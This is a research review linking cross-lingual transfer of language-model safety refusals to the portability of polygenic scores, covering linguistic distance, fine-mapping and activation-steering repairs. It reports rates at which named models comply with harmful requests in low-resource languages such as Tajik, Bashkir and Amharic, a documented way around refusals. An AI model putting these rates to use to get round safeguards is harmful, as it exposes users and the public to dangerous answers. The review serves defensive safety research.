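In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (August 2026), Zhou, Salhan and colleagues controlled for the amount of data by using small language models that had each learned a single language, from quantities of text matched for information content. They gave pairs of models the same sentences in translation and compared the models' internal representations, counting two models as similar if sentences that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. On this scale, where 1 is a perfect match,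 the English and German models scored 0.82 and the Chinese and Arabic models scored 0.64.

| Predictor | Correlation with similarity, 36 language pairs |
|---|---|
| Grammatical distance | −0.60 |
| Distance by descent | −0.45 |
| How poorly the models had learned their languages | −0.44 |
| Geographic distance | −0.39 |
| Difference in sound inventories | −0.21 (could be chance) |

Grammatical distance improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for how well the models had learned their languages. This is good evidence that distance itself matters, because the amount of text can't explain the improvement. However, the 36 pairs come from only nine languages, so they contain much less independent information than 36 separate observations would. The amount of data also mattered, since similarity rose steadily as the researchers increased each model's training text from 5 to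 1,000 megabytes.

The results of Harmsen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Harmsen and colleagues scored predictions for languages left out of the fitting, which is harder than correlating two sets of known numbers. Their measurements also came from real multilingual training, where data quantity and quality vary. Linguistic distance may have a real effect that is hard to detect without equalizing the data.

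The best measure of linguistic distance also varies by task. In tests covering 263 languages, Blaschke and colleagues found that similarity in grammar was the best predictor for labelling parts of speech and parsing sentences, while shared three-letter sequences were the best predictor for a simple topic classifier. Recognising a harmful request is arguably more like classifying a topic than parsing a sentence, so grammar may not predict refusal as well.

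Results conflict even for topics. Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used six measures of language distance to choose a source language for each of ten tasks. On one topic test with an older multilingual model, always choosing English gave performance 13% below the best achievable, while relying on any single distance gave performance 24% to 35% below it. On another topic test with the same model, the shortfall was 45% with English and 30% with an average of the six distances. They recommend combining distances when nobody has transfer results for the task itself.

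Linguistic distance is a better predictor in hate-speech detection, a task closer to safety. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) examined detectors trained in one language and used in another. Their success tracked linguistic similarity more closely than differences in dataset size. The best transfer was from Urdu to Hindi, which are very similar languages, but Arabic to Urdu also worked well, although they belong to different families.

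*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with safety training in a single language. Training in English gave the lowest harmful compliance across the languages tested. The results also showed some patterns of linguistic similarity, but if similarity alone determined the outcome, the best training language would vary with the target language. Llama models learn mostly from English text, so this could be another case where a language looks like a good source because the model has seen so much of it.

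### Five languages in one model

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with harmful requests in five languages. The languages' resource classes use a common scale of 0 (least data) to 5 (most).

| Language | Family | Resource class | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European (Germanic) | 5 | 4.9% |
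| Belarusian | Indo-European (Slavic) | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | Niger-Congo | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | Turkic | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | Indo-European (Iranian) | 1 | 92.0% |

The order follows resource class, with compliance rising each time the class drops. Descent doesn't explain it, because the model complied far more often in Tajik, a distant relative of English, than in Yoruba, which is unrelated to English. Script doesn't explain it either, since Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet and Belarusian uses Cyrillic.

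Five languages can't settle the question, however. If resource class were irrelevant, the order of the four languages other than English would still match it this well one time in twelve. Distance from London predicts the order nearly as well, with only Yoruba and Bashkir reversed. Minsk is about 1,900 km away, Ufa (the capital of Bashkortostan) 3,700 km, Lagos 5,000 km and Dushanbe 5,400 km. Grammar could also explain the pattern, since English, Belarusian and Yoruba normally put the verb before the object, while Bashkir and Tajik put it after.

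The compliance rates for Bashkir and Tajik may also overstate the danger, because Ivanova counts every response that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if it's too garbled to be useful.

Other models produce different orders. Neuwinger and colleagues give rates of harmful compliance by language for the open models in their 60-language study, including these:

| Language | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
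|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Danish | 11.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Belarusian | 26.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Amharic | 2.8% | 9.4% | 17.2% |

Llama and Apertus were least safe in Amharic, which is distant from English and has little training text, so either factor could explain the result. Olmo was safer in Chinese and Amharic than in Dutch and Danish, two of English's closest relatives. Distance can't explain Olmo's low rate of harmful answers in Amharic, and scarce data can explain it only if the model understood too little Amharic to give a harmful answer.

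In Belarusian, the rates across all eight models ranged from 0% to 26.8%. One of the models at 0% was Qwen3.5-27B, a later release from the developer of Ivanova's model, although the two studies used different prompts and judges. Belarusian's distance from English is the same for every model, so it can't account for such a wide range of rates.

A better test would use a language that is close to English but has little text. Nigerian Pidgin comes close, since it takes most of its vocabulary from English, though its grammar is quite different. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers 15 percentage points more often in Pidgin than in English, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them one point less often. Results in Yoruba ranged from 23 points worse than in English for GPT-4o Mini to 35 points better for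 Aya 101. A shared vocabulary evidently doesn't guarantee that refusals transfer, and the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice between Pidgin and Yoruba.

### Separating distance from data

Linguistic distance from English can correlate with the safety gap even if it has no effect on the gap. Suppose scarcity of text correlates at 0.7 with both distance and the safety gap. Distance will then correlate with the gap at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, only because distant languages tend to have less text.

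The amount of text is only one confounder. Distant languages more often use another script, and tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a model to read, tend to split text in these languages into more pieces. Models are also less competent in many of these languages, and test prompts may be translated less well into them. Translation quality seems the least important of these for safety, since it explained only about 1% of the prompt-specific gaps that Zhang and colleagues measured.

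Tokenization and script seem to matter less once researchers control for resources. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that, across 16 languages, the number of tokens per word correlated at 0.455 with how much comprehension a model lost. Controlling for resource class reduced that correlation to 0.100. With the same control, the correlation for non-Latin script was 0.122. Sixteen languages are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

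A model's general competence in a language is harder to rule out as a predictor of the safety gap. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that this competence predicted how similar models' answers were in each language, while the size of the language's Wikipedia, its tokenization and the complexity of its word forms did not. Refusal may work differently. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused harmful requests less often in lower-resource languages but often still answered harmless ones. A general loss of ability to follow instructions would have affected both.

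No published study appears to have regressed refusal rates on linguistic distance while controlling for each language's share of the training data. The nearest equivalent is a study of school mathematics. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on matching word problems in 15 languages and estimated the effects of several factors together. It measured a language's resources by its number of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web.

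An increase of one standard deviation in web text raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.77, while the same increase in grammatical distance from English lowered them by 0.25. For a model that solves 70% of the problems, the score would rise to about 83% in the first case and fall to about 65% in the second. The amount of web text had about three times the effect of distance. The gap between high- and low-resource languages was smaller in larger models, but model size made no detectable difference to the effect of distance.

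Even the smaller effect may not be due to grammar. Grammatical distance correlated at 0.8 with the number of pieces the tokenizers produced, so the estimate for distance includes much of the effect of tokenization. Separating the effects of two predictors that correlate at 0.8 takes about 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.8 times as much data as separating those of unrelated ones. But controlling for tokenization could hide part of any real effect of distance. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that words are split less well when the languages in a model are more distant from each other. If so, tokenization is one of the ways distance does harm.

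Geneticists face a similar problem because ancestry is correlated with income, neighbourhood and health care, and deprivation predicts individual errors about as well as genetic distance does. Geneticists can't assign people a different ancestry or childhood, but developers could test the effect of data directly by training the same model on more or less Belarusian text.

A geneticist can usually find out whose genomes went into a polygenic score, but few AI developers publish how much text, or how many safety examples, they used in each language. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that separating the effects of pretraining from those of safety training requires training information for each language. The open models Apertus and Olmo are a possible place to start, since researchers can inspect their pretraining data and Neuwinger and colleagues have already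 tested both in 60 languages.

So far, scarce data has more support than linguistic distance as a predictor of how well models do on average in a language, though most of the evidence comes from tasks other than refusal. Neither helps much to predict which model will fail in which language. In the mathematics study, adding the language measures explained 92% of the differences between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. Predictions for a given model in an unseen language were off by 6.0 percentage points on average. Testing the model on ten problem templates in that language cut the error to 4.2 points.

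## Fine-mapping and the test of shared genetic causes

Ideally, a developer would teach a model what makes a request harmful, because that lesson should hold in any language. Similarly, a polygenic score should keep more of its accuracy in people unlike the training group if it uses the variants that cause a trait instead of markers near them. Fine-mapping, the statistical search for those causal variants, can improve a score's portability only if the variants have similar effects in different populations.

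If populations share causal variants, using those variants in polygenic scores could make the scores much more accurate across populations. When Wang and colleagues simulated traits with the same genetic effects in everyone, scores built from markers kept 46% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry. By their formula, the scores would have kept about 93% if the markers had been the causal variants.

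### African and European segments in the same people

Comparing a variant's effect in Nigerians and Germans is difficult because the two groups also differ in diet, health care and much else. Hou, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Causal effects on complex traits are similar for common variants*, avoided much of this problem by making the comparison within individuals. African Americans typically have both African and European ancestors within the past 5 to 15 generations, so their chromosomes are a mosaic of African and European segments. The researchers gave each variant two effects, one for each kind of segment:

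trait = Σₛ (aₛAₛ + eₛEₛ) + other factors + noise

Here aₛ and eₛ are the numbers of copies of variant *s* that a person carries on African and European segments, and Aₛ and Eₛ are the effects of each copy. Researchers assume that the pairs of effects follow a joint normal distribution, which lets them estimate the correlation between A and E across the genome without knowing any single variant's effect. A correlation of 1 means variants have the same effects on both kinds of segment.

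Across 38 traits and 53,001 people from three cohorts, the correlation was 0.95, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 0.97. Hou and colleagues compared this with correlations between separate populations. The last column shows the square of each correlation, because the formula for relative accuracy multiplies a score's accuracy by that square.

| Comparison | Traits | Correlation of effects | Squared |
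|---|---|---|---|
| African and European segments in the same people | 38 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| People in Japan and people of European ancestry in Britain | 31 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| People of African and European ancestry in Britain | 26 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.95 between genetic effects in two groups would reduce a score's accuracy by about a tenth, and a correlation of 0.50 would reduce it by three quarters. If African and European DNA have nearly the same effects in the same people, something else must lower the correlation between groups. Hou and colleagues suggest that different environments change the effects of variants. Researchers may also be using the same name for different traits. For example, different diagnostic criteria may explain why the estimated effects on depression are less similar between East Asians and Europeans.

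The lower correlations also matter for portability, because doctors would use a polygenic score on people in their own environments. Adjusting the 46% from the simulations for a correlation of 0.95 leaves about 41% of the accuracy, and adjusting it for a correlation of 0.50 leaves about 12%. The 22% that Martin and colleagues measured for African ancestry is between the two, though they studied different traits.

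The 0.95 is an average across traits, and many of the single-trait estimates are very uncertain. Height, with data from 49,605 people, was the only trait whose correlation was reliably below 1, at 0.94. For years of education, with data from 3,324 people, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.94.

Hou and colleagues also left out variants with a frequency below 0.5% in either ancestry, so their result doesn't show how many genetic causes exist in only one ancestry. Because both kinds of segment share the rest of the genome, the comparison could miss a variant whose effect depends on distant DNA. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* criticizes such comparisons but still describes highly correlated effects as an emerging consensus.

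### Exceptions and apparent exceptions

Marigorta and Navarro (2013), in *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants*, surveyed 28 diseases and found that variants' effects on risk correlated strongly between Europeans and East Asians, which suggests shared genetic causes. Far fewer studies had tried to replicate the findings in people of African ancestry.

Immune traits may be an exception, since the estimated effects of many variants in the lymphocyte score change sign away from the training sample. Hou and colleagues had lymphocyte counts for only 3,935 people, and their plausible values for the correlation run from 0 to 0.60 and from 0.66 to 1, so they could rule out very little. For the total white blood cell count, with 12,755 people, the estimate was 0.93, with a range of 0.70 to 1. Common variants therefore seem to affect that count similarly on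 both kinds of segment. But natural selection can make a variant common in one population and very rare in another, as with the Duffy-null variant, and the 0.5% cut-off would exclude such variants.

Alcohol consumption is another possible exception. *Genetic correlation for alcohol consumption between Europeans and East Asians* estimates that only about 42% of the common variants that affect drinking in either population affect it in both.

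The largest apparent exception comes from *Diversity and scale*, a study of 2,068 traits in the Million Veteran Program, an American research cohort. The study fine-mapped each population separately and then merged the results. Of 57,601 signals, 93% appeared in only one population. But a small sample can easily miss a cause that a large one detects, so this doesn't mean that 93% of causes are specific to one population.

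Yuan, Longchamps and colleagues (2023) show in *Fine-mapping across diverse ancestries drives the discovery of putative causal variants* that the measured correlation of genetic effects between populations depends heavily on sample size. They took variants that were very likely to be causal, compared their effects in Europeans and in 92,615 people from the Taiwan Biobank, and found a correlation of 0.79. When they repeated the analysis with only 27,033 of the Taiwanese participants, the correlation fell to 0.29, although the biology was the same. The correlation between European and African ancestry was 0.21, but they had at most 6,570 people of African ancestry, so most of the shortfall could be noise.

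Markers can also create false differences. Hou and colleagues studied 217 pairs of traits and strongly associated variants, measuring one variant's effect at a time. Effects on European segments were about 0.82 times those on African segments. The ratio rose to 0.93 after the researchers removed 24 pairs from the region containing the alpha-globin genes, where several causal variants lie close together. If these variants are more strongly correlated on African segments, each one's measured effect there includes more of its neighbours' effects, so the measured effects differ even if the causal effects are identical.

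### From a region to a credible set

An association study usually identifies a region of the genome rather than a single cause. Yuan and colleagues ran simulations on stretches of one million DNA letters, each with 6,548 variants on average. Hundreds of variants in a region may have similar p-values, though only one or a few of them may be causes and the rest markers.

Fine-mapping starts by listing the variants in the region as candidates. In the simplest version, analysts assume that exactly one of them is causal. For each candidate *j*, they calculate a Bayes factor, BFⱼ, which measures how much better the data fit if *j* is the cause than if the region has no cause. If all candidates were equally likely at the start, then

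probability that *j* is the cause = BFⱼ / Σₖ BFₖ

The analysts then rank the candidates by probability and add them to a set, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities total at least 95%. These variants form the 95% credible set. If five candidates have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12%, 2% and 1%, the set contains the first three, which total 97%. A smaller set means the analysts have located the cause more precisely.

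Many regions contain more than one causal variant. SuSiE (Sum of Single Effects), a widely used method, treats a region's influence as the sum of several effects, each from one variant, and produces a credible set for each effect.

### How a second ancestry identifies the cause

Suppose that variant A raises a trait in everyone and variant B has no effect on it. In Europeans, the two variants have a correlation of 0.99. In a large European study, A has a z-score (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of 8.0, and B, by chance, has 8.1. In people of African ancestry, the correlation is only 0.1, and in a much smaller study A has a z-score of 4.0 and B has 0.4.

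In large samples, a variant's Bayes factor is roughly proportional to e^(z²/2), so the odds that A rather than B is the cause are

e^((z²_A − z²_B)/2)

For the European study, this is e^((64 − 65.61)/2), or about 0.45, which gives A a probability of 31%. For the African-ancestry study, it is e^((16 − 0.16)/2), or about 2,750. Multiplying the two gives combined odds of about 1,230 to 1 in favor of A.

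| | European study | African-ancestry study | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score of A | 8.0 | 4.0 | |
| z-score of B | 8.1 | 0.4 | |
| Probability that A is the cause | 31% | 99.96% | 99.9% |
| 95% credible set | A and B | A | A |

The European study provides strong evidence that the region matters but slightly stronger support for the wrong variant. Adding more Europeans would help only slowly, because almost everyone who carries one allele also carries the other. The African-ancestry study is too small to pass the usual significance cut-off on its own, since its z-score of 4 corresponds to a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, but it still provides enough evidence to tell which variant is the cause. The calculation assumes that both populations have the same cause, so this use of fine-mapping also depends on shared causes.

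The correlation between two real variants can differ this much between populations. *Multi-ancestry meta-analysis of keloids uncovers novel susceptibility loci in diverse populations*, a study of raised scars, describes two variants near the gene *DUSP10* with a squared correlation of 0.48 in European populations and 0.003 in African ones.

Yuan and colleagues built SuSiEx, which extends SuSiE to several populations. It assumes that populations share causal variants but lets effect sizes differ between them, even down to zero. They tested it on 500 simulated causes, starting with 50,000 Europeans and then adding 50,000 people from one population.

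| People in the study | Causes located with over 95% probability | Median size of credible set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 European | 18 | 11 variants |
| 100,000 European | 26 | 8 variants |
| 50,000 European, 50,000 East Asian | 44 | 7 variants |
| 50,000 European, 50,000 African | 78 | 5 variants |

Adding African participants located 60 more genetic causes, compared with 8 more from adding the same number of Europeans. African populations help most because their blocks of correlated variants are shorter. Rossen, Shi and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in simulations with genomes from All of Us. Their method, MultiSuSiE, had more power to find causes with 36,000 people each of African, Latino and European ancestry than SuSiE did with 109,000 Europeans.

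The gains were smaller in real cohorts, which are less balanced. For 25 traits, Yuan and colleagues combined up to 419,807 Europeans with the 92,615 Taiwanese participants and the 6,570 people of African ancestry. The average credible set shrank only from 30.5 variants with Europeans alone to 28.0 with all three populations. But SuSiEx found 2,278 credible sets that were missed when each population was analyzed separately. One contains a single variant, in the gene *TRIM5*, that is associated with bilirubin, a pigment in the blood. The variant missed the significance cut-off in all three populations, but its probability of being causal was above 99% when they were analyzed together.

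### What fine-mapping has added to prediction

Finding more causal variants improves portability only if those variants predict better in other populations. In *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this for six traits, using variants fine-mapped in Europeans to predict the traits in people of African, East Asian and South Asian ancestry. Variants that were more likely to be causal kept more of their predictive accuracy, as we would expect if populations share causes.

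PolyPred, which Weissbrod and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this principle by estimating causal effects through fine-mapping and using them for prediction, so that the score depends less on markers. In the review *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations*, Krieger (2026) concludes that such methods are most likely to help when researchers can locate causes well, which takes good fine-mapping and reliable information about what different parts of the genome do.

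Functional annotations record information about a variant, such as whether it changes a protein or lies in DNA that has barely changed during mammalian evolution. *Leveraging functional genomic annotations and genome coverage to improve polygenic prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SBayesRC, which uses 96 annotations. SBayesRC estimates from the whole genome how often variants with each annotation have an effect and how large those effects tend to be, so it doesn't start by treating all variants as equally likely causes.

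Annotations can help distinguish a causal variant from others that are closely correlated with it. Near the gene *FTO*, which affects body mass index, five variants are almost perfectly correlated in Europeans, with squared correlations of at least 0.997. Earlier experiments had identified one of them as a cause. Wu and colleagues found that a method without annotations ranked a different variant highest. SBayesRC, which uses annotations, ranked the known cause highest, probably because that position is conserved across species, but gave it a probability of only 47%.

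Zheng and colleagues trained SBayesRC on Europeans in UK Biobank using about 7 million variants, and compared it with an earlier method that used about 1 million variants and no annotations.

| Ancestry of the people tested | Average relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| European | 14% |
| South Asian | 16% |
| East Asian | 23% |
| African | 34% |

The gains are largest in the groups where accuracy is lowest, but they close little of the gap. If a score is 22% as accurate in people of African ancestry as in Europeans, and accuracy then rises by 34% in the first group and 14% in the second, the score becomes about 26% as accurate in people of African ancestry as in Europeans.

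Much of the gain depended on having the causal variants in the data. Among Europeans, using 7 million variants without annotations improved accuracy by 2.8%, and using 1 million variants with annotations improved it by 3.2%. Using 7 million variants with annotations improved it by 14.2%. Zheng and colleagues explain that when a causal variant is missing, a marker stands in for it, and the marker may have the wrong annotation. For example, a marker in inactive DNA might stand in for a variant that changes a protein, and the annotations would then lower the marker's weight when they should raise it.

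SBayesRC was also 15.4% more accurate than a version of PolyPred, averaged over the three non-European groups. However, SBayesRC's own developers made this comparison, and the method's results were less consistent in later studies of two diseases.

### Atrial fibrillation and stroke

Haydarlou, Kramarenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-trait polygenic risk scores improve genomic prediction of atrial fibrillation*, used SBayesRC to predict atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Their training data included 269,746 patients from several ancestries. They used the odds ratio per standard deviation to compare their scores with a leading earlier one. An odds ratio of 1.5 means the odds of having the disease are 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the score.

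Training SBayesRC on each ancestry separately didn't reliably help. The odds ratio was 0.13 higher than the earlier score's in people of European ancestry, but 0.04 lower in people of African ancestry and 0.26 lower in the admixed American group. A single SBayesRC score trained on all ancestries together did better than the earlier score in every group. But it was also trained on about 88,000 more patients, so the improvement can't all be attributed to annotations.

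The researchers then added scores for seven related traits, including heart failure and height, and weighted them for each ancestry. This increased the explained variation by 56% in people of African ancestry, 34% in the admixed American group and 12% in Europeans. The increase was 71% in South Asians, but that group had only 90 patients. Even then, the AUC was 0.65 in Europeans and 0.57 in people of African ancestry, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

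Annotations helped even less with ischemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. Armstrong, Srinivasasainagendra and colleagues expected annotations to be especially useful for non-European populations. In *Evaluation of functional annotation-informed and ancestry-specific polygenic risk scores for ischemic stroke* (2026), they compared SBayesRC with PRS-CS, which doesn't use annotations.

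In one group of 11,459 Americans of European ancestry, SBayesRC had an odds ratio for stroke of 1.24 per standard deviation, compared with 1.09 and 1.11 for two versions of PRS-CS. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, and in a larger European-ancestry group from All of Us, every method had an odds ratio between 1.10 and 1.16. Among 29,594 African-ancestry participants in All of Us, none of the scores had a detectable association with stroke. In a second African-ancestry group, a version of PRS-CS had a modest association with strokes of all types.

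The sizes of the training samples probably explain much of this difference. The European-ancestry scores came from a study of 1,296,908 people, about 62 times as many as the 20,924 in the study used for the African-ancestry scores. The All of Us test group also had only 311 African-ancestry stroke patients, so the researchers could have missed a weak association. Zheng and colleagues found that annotations tend to help more when the training study is small. The stroke results suggest a limit to this, since annotations can help identify likely causes but don't provide evidence about their effects.

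### Tiny effects and different environments

Fine-mapping has so far located very few of the variants that affect complex traits. Across 48 traits, with an average of 291,000 people per study, Wu and colleagues estimate that their credible sets capture 0.9% of causal variants. The captured variants have unusually large effects and account for about 18% of the heritability that common variants explain. The other 99% have effects so small that their signals are hard to separate from noise, and even harder to separate from the signals of nearby variants.

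Larger studies would help, but only gradually. Wu and colleagues predict that with 2 million people per trait, fine-mapping would capture about 10% of causal variants and 58% of the heritability. Capturing half the heritability would take about 1 million people for blood cell traits and about 4 million for cognitive traits. Until studies reach these sizes, most of the variants in a score will be markers rather than causal variants.

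These predictions apply to variation within the population studied, so data from a million more Europeans would add almost no information about variants absent in Europe.

Even a complete list of causal variants would not make a score fully portable if the variants' effects differ between populations. Researchers would have to measure the trait in each new population and re-estimate the effects. If the effects differ because of diet or health care, the new estimates could also become outdated when those change.

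## Whether models recognise harm in languages where they fail to refuse

Common genetic variants mostly have similar effects in different populations, even where polygenic scores predict poorly. Similarly, language models might recognise harm even in languages where they fail to refuse. A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. Refusal rates don't distinguish between these two failures, which need different remedies. A model that can't recognise harmful requests in Swahili needs to learn more about them, while one that can may need only a small adjustment.

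### Reading harmfulness from a model's activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) in a request as a list of numbers, called activations. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 numbers per token. Researchers usually look at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole request.

They run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model and average each set's activations at one layer. The difference between the averages gives a harmfulness direction, v, and any new request then gets a score:

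v = (harmful average − harmless average) / (length of that difference)

score = h · v

Here h is the list of activations for the new request. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, with averages of (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). A request with activations (4, 2) scores 4.4, close to the harmful average of 4.6 and far from the harmless average of −0.4.

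Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse the others, so a single direction is a reasonable starting point. Researchers measure how well the scores work with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance).

A score like this could reflect the model's judgement that a request is harmful or its decision to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a separate direction in a model's activations for each. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction could lead the model to treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request.

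### A weaker signal that still separates requests

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto measured refusals and harmfulness scores in 23 languages. They classed languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl as high-resource and those that make up less than 0.1% as low-resource. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

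| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The true refusal rates in low-resource languages are probably even lower than those reported. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and in an audit of 600 of them it counted 146 refusals where human annotators counted 127. Under its instructions, a garbled or irrelevant reply also counts as a failure to refuse, so some of these failures would not have helped a criminal.

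Aziz and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests even in languages where the models seldom refused. Most AUCs were above 0.85, and even the lowest were far above chance. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average.

An invented example shows how lower scores could prevent refusals. Suppose that harmful requests in English score 10 on average, harmless ones score 2, and the model refuses any request that scores above 6. In Amharic, the averages are 5 and 1, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The AUC in Amharic is 0.998, but the model refuses only 16% of harmful requests. With a cut-off of 3, it would refuse 98% of them and only 2% of the harmless ones.

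A real model doesn't have one explicit cut-off, so the researchers tested the idea by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations. This restored many refusals. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones, as we would expect if scores in those languages start lower.

### Repairing refusals with 64 examples

Aziz and colleagues also built a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from the model's activations along ten harmfulness directions. If a request is classified as harmful, the system adds the main direction to push the model towards refusing. They trained the classifier on high-resource languages, either alone or with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

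They measured success by selectivity, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. These are the averages for the six low-resource languages, in percentage points:

| Model | Unmodified | Repair without target-language examples | Repair with 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

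Across the three models, the repair with target-language examples raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 10% to 12.7%. Without those examples, the repair still gave Gemma and Qwen most of their improvement, but it made Llama worse.

The examples often helped in other languages too. In Gemma, a classifier given examples in one low-resource language did about as well in the other five as in that language. Transfer was less reliable in Llama. The researchers found no consistent pattern by language family or script, though six languages are too few to rule one out. This result fits the weak evidence elsewhere that linguistic distance matters.

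The failures that remained after the repair had different causes in different models. In 68% of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly labelled the request as harmful, but the model answered even with the added push. In Amharic, this happened with more than half of all harmful requests to Qwen. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had mistaken the request for harmless. The study's title therefore describes Qwen better than Gemma, although Gemma had far fewer remaining failures.

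On IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests adapted to Indonesian culture and written in Indonesian and three regional languages, the repair raised refusals from 6% to 68% in Qwen and from 15% to 89% in Gemma. Adding the direction to every request, without the classifier, raised refusals slightly further. These results show that adding the direction works on locally written requests, but they don't show how many harmless requests it would block, because the set contains none.

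The same kind of intervention worked less well in some of the languages Ivanova studied. Adding the English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B reduced harmful compliance from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were also much less distinct in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian, so recalibration may not be enough for the least-covered languages.

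### A study that found almost no shared signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each that sounded natural in their own culture. The researchers calculated one difference between harmful and harmless averages in English, r_E, and another in each African language, r_A. They then measured how much of the English difference was present in the other language:

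retained signal = (r_A · r_E) / (r_E · r_E) × 100%

A value of 100% would mean that harmful and harmless requests are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. A negative value means that the harmful requests lie on the harmless side. These are the results for the literal translations at layer 16 of each model:

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
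| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10%, and half of the values are negative. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models understand the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. They point out that the literal and adapted questions produced nearly identical directions, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. But they calculated both directions by subtracting the same average for harmless text. If the harmful questions differ from that text in style, the two directions will look alike whether or not the model understands the harm.

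One of the researchers' main examples is also unclear. They cite Mistral's offer in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods as a case of the model understanding a request and complying, but their notes on the same exchange describe the model's understanding as limited.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies share two languages and two models, so we can compare four cases directly:

| Model and language | Harmful requests refused, Aziz and colleagues | English signal retained, Oppong and colleagues |
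|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 38.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9% | −1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Amharic | 9.8% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4% | −1.2% |

Swahili in Llama ranks first on both measures, which is mildly encouraging. But Aziz and colleagues separated harmful from harmless requests well above chance in all four cases, including the three where Oppong and colleagues found a negative signal.

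A small signal can still separate harmful from harmless requests well, because the AUC depends on the gap between the two groups' average scores relative to the spread within each group. Suppose the gap is 10 in English and 0.9 in Twi, so Twi retains 9% of the English gap. The AUC in Twi is 0.98 if the standard deviation within each group is 0.3, but only 0.58 if it is 3.

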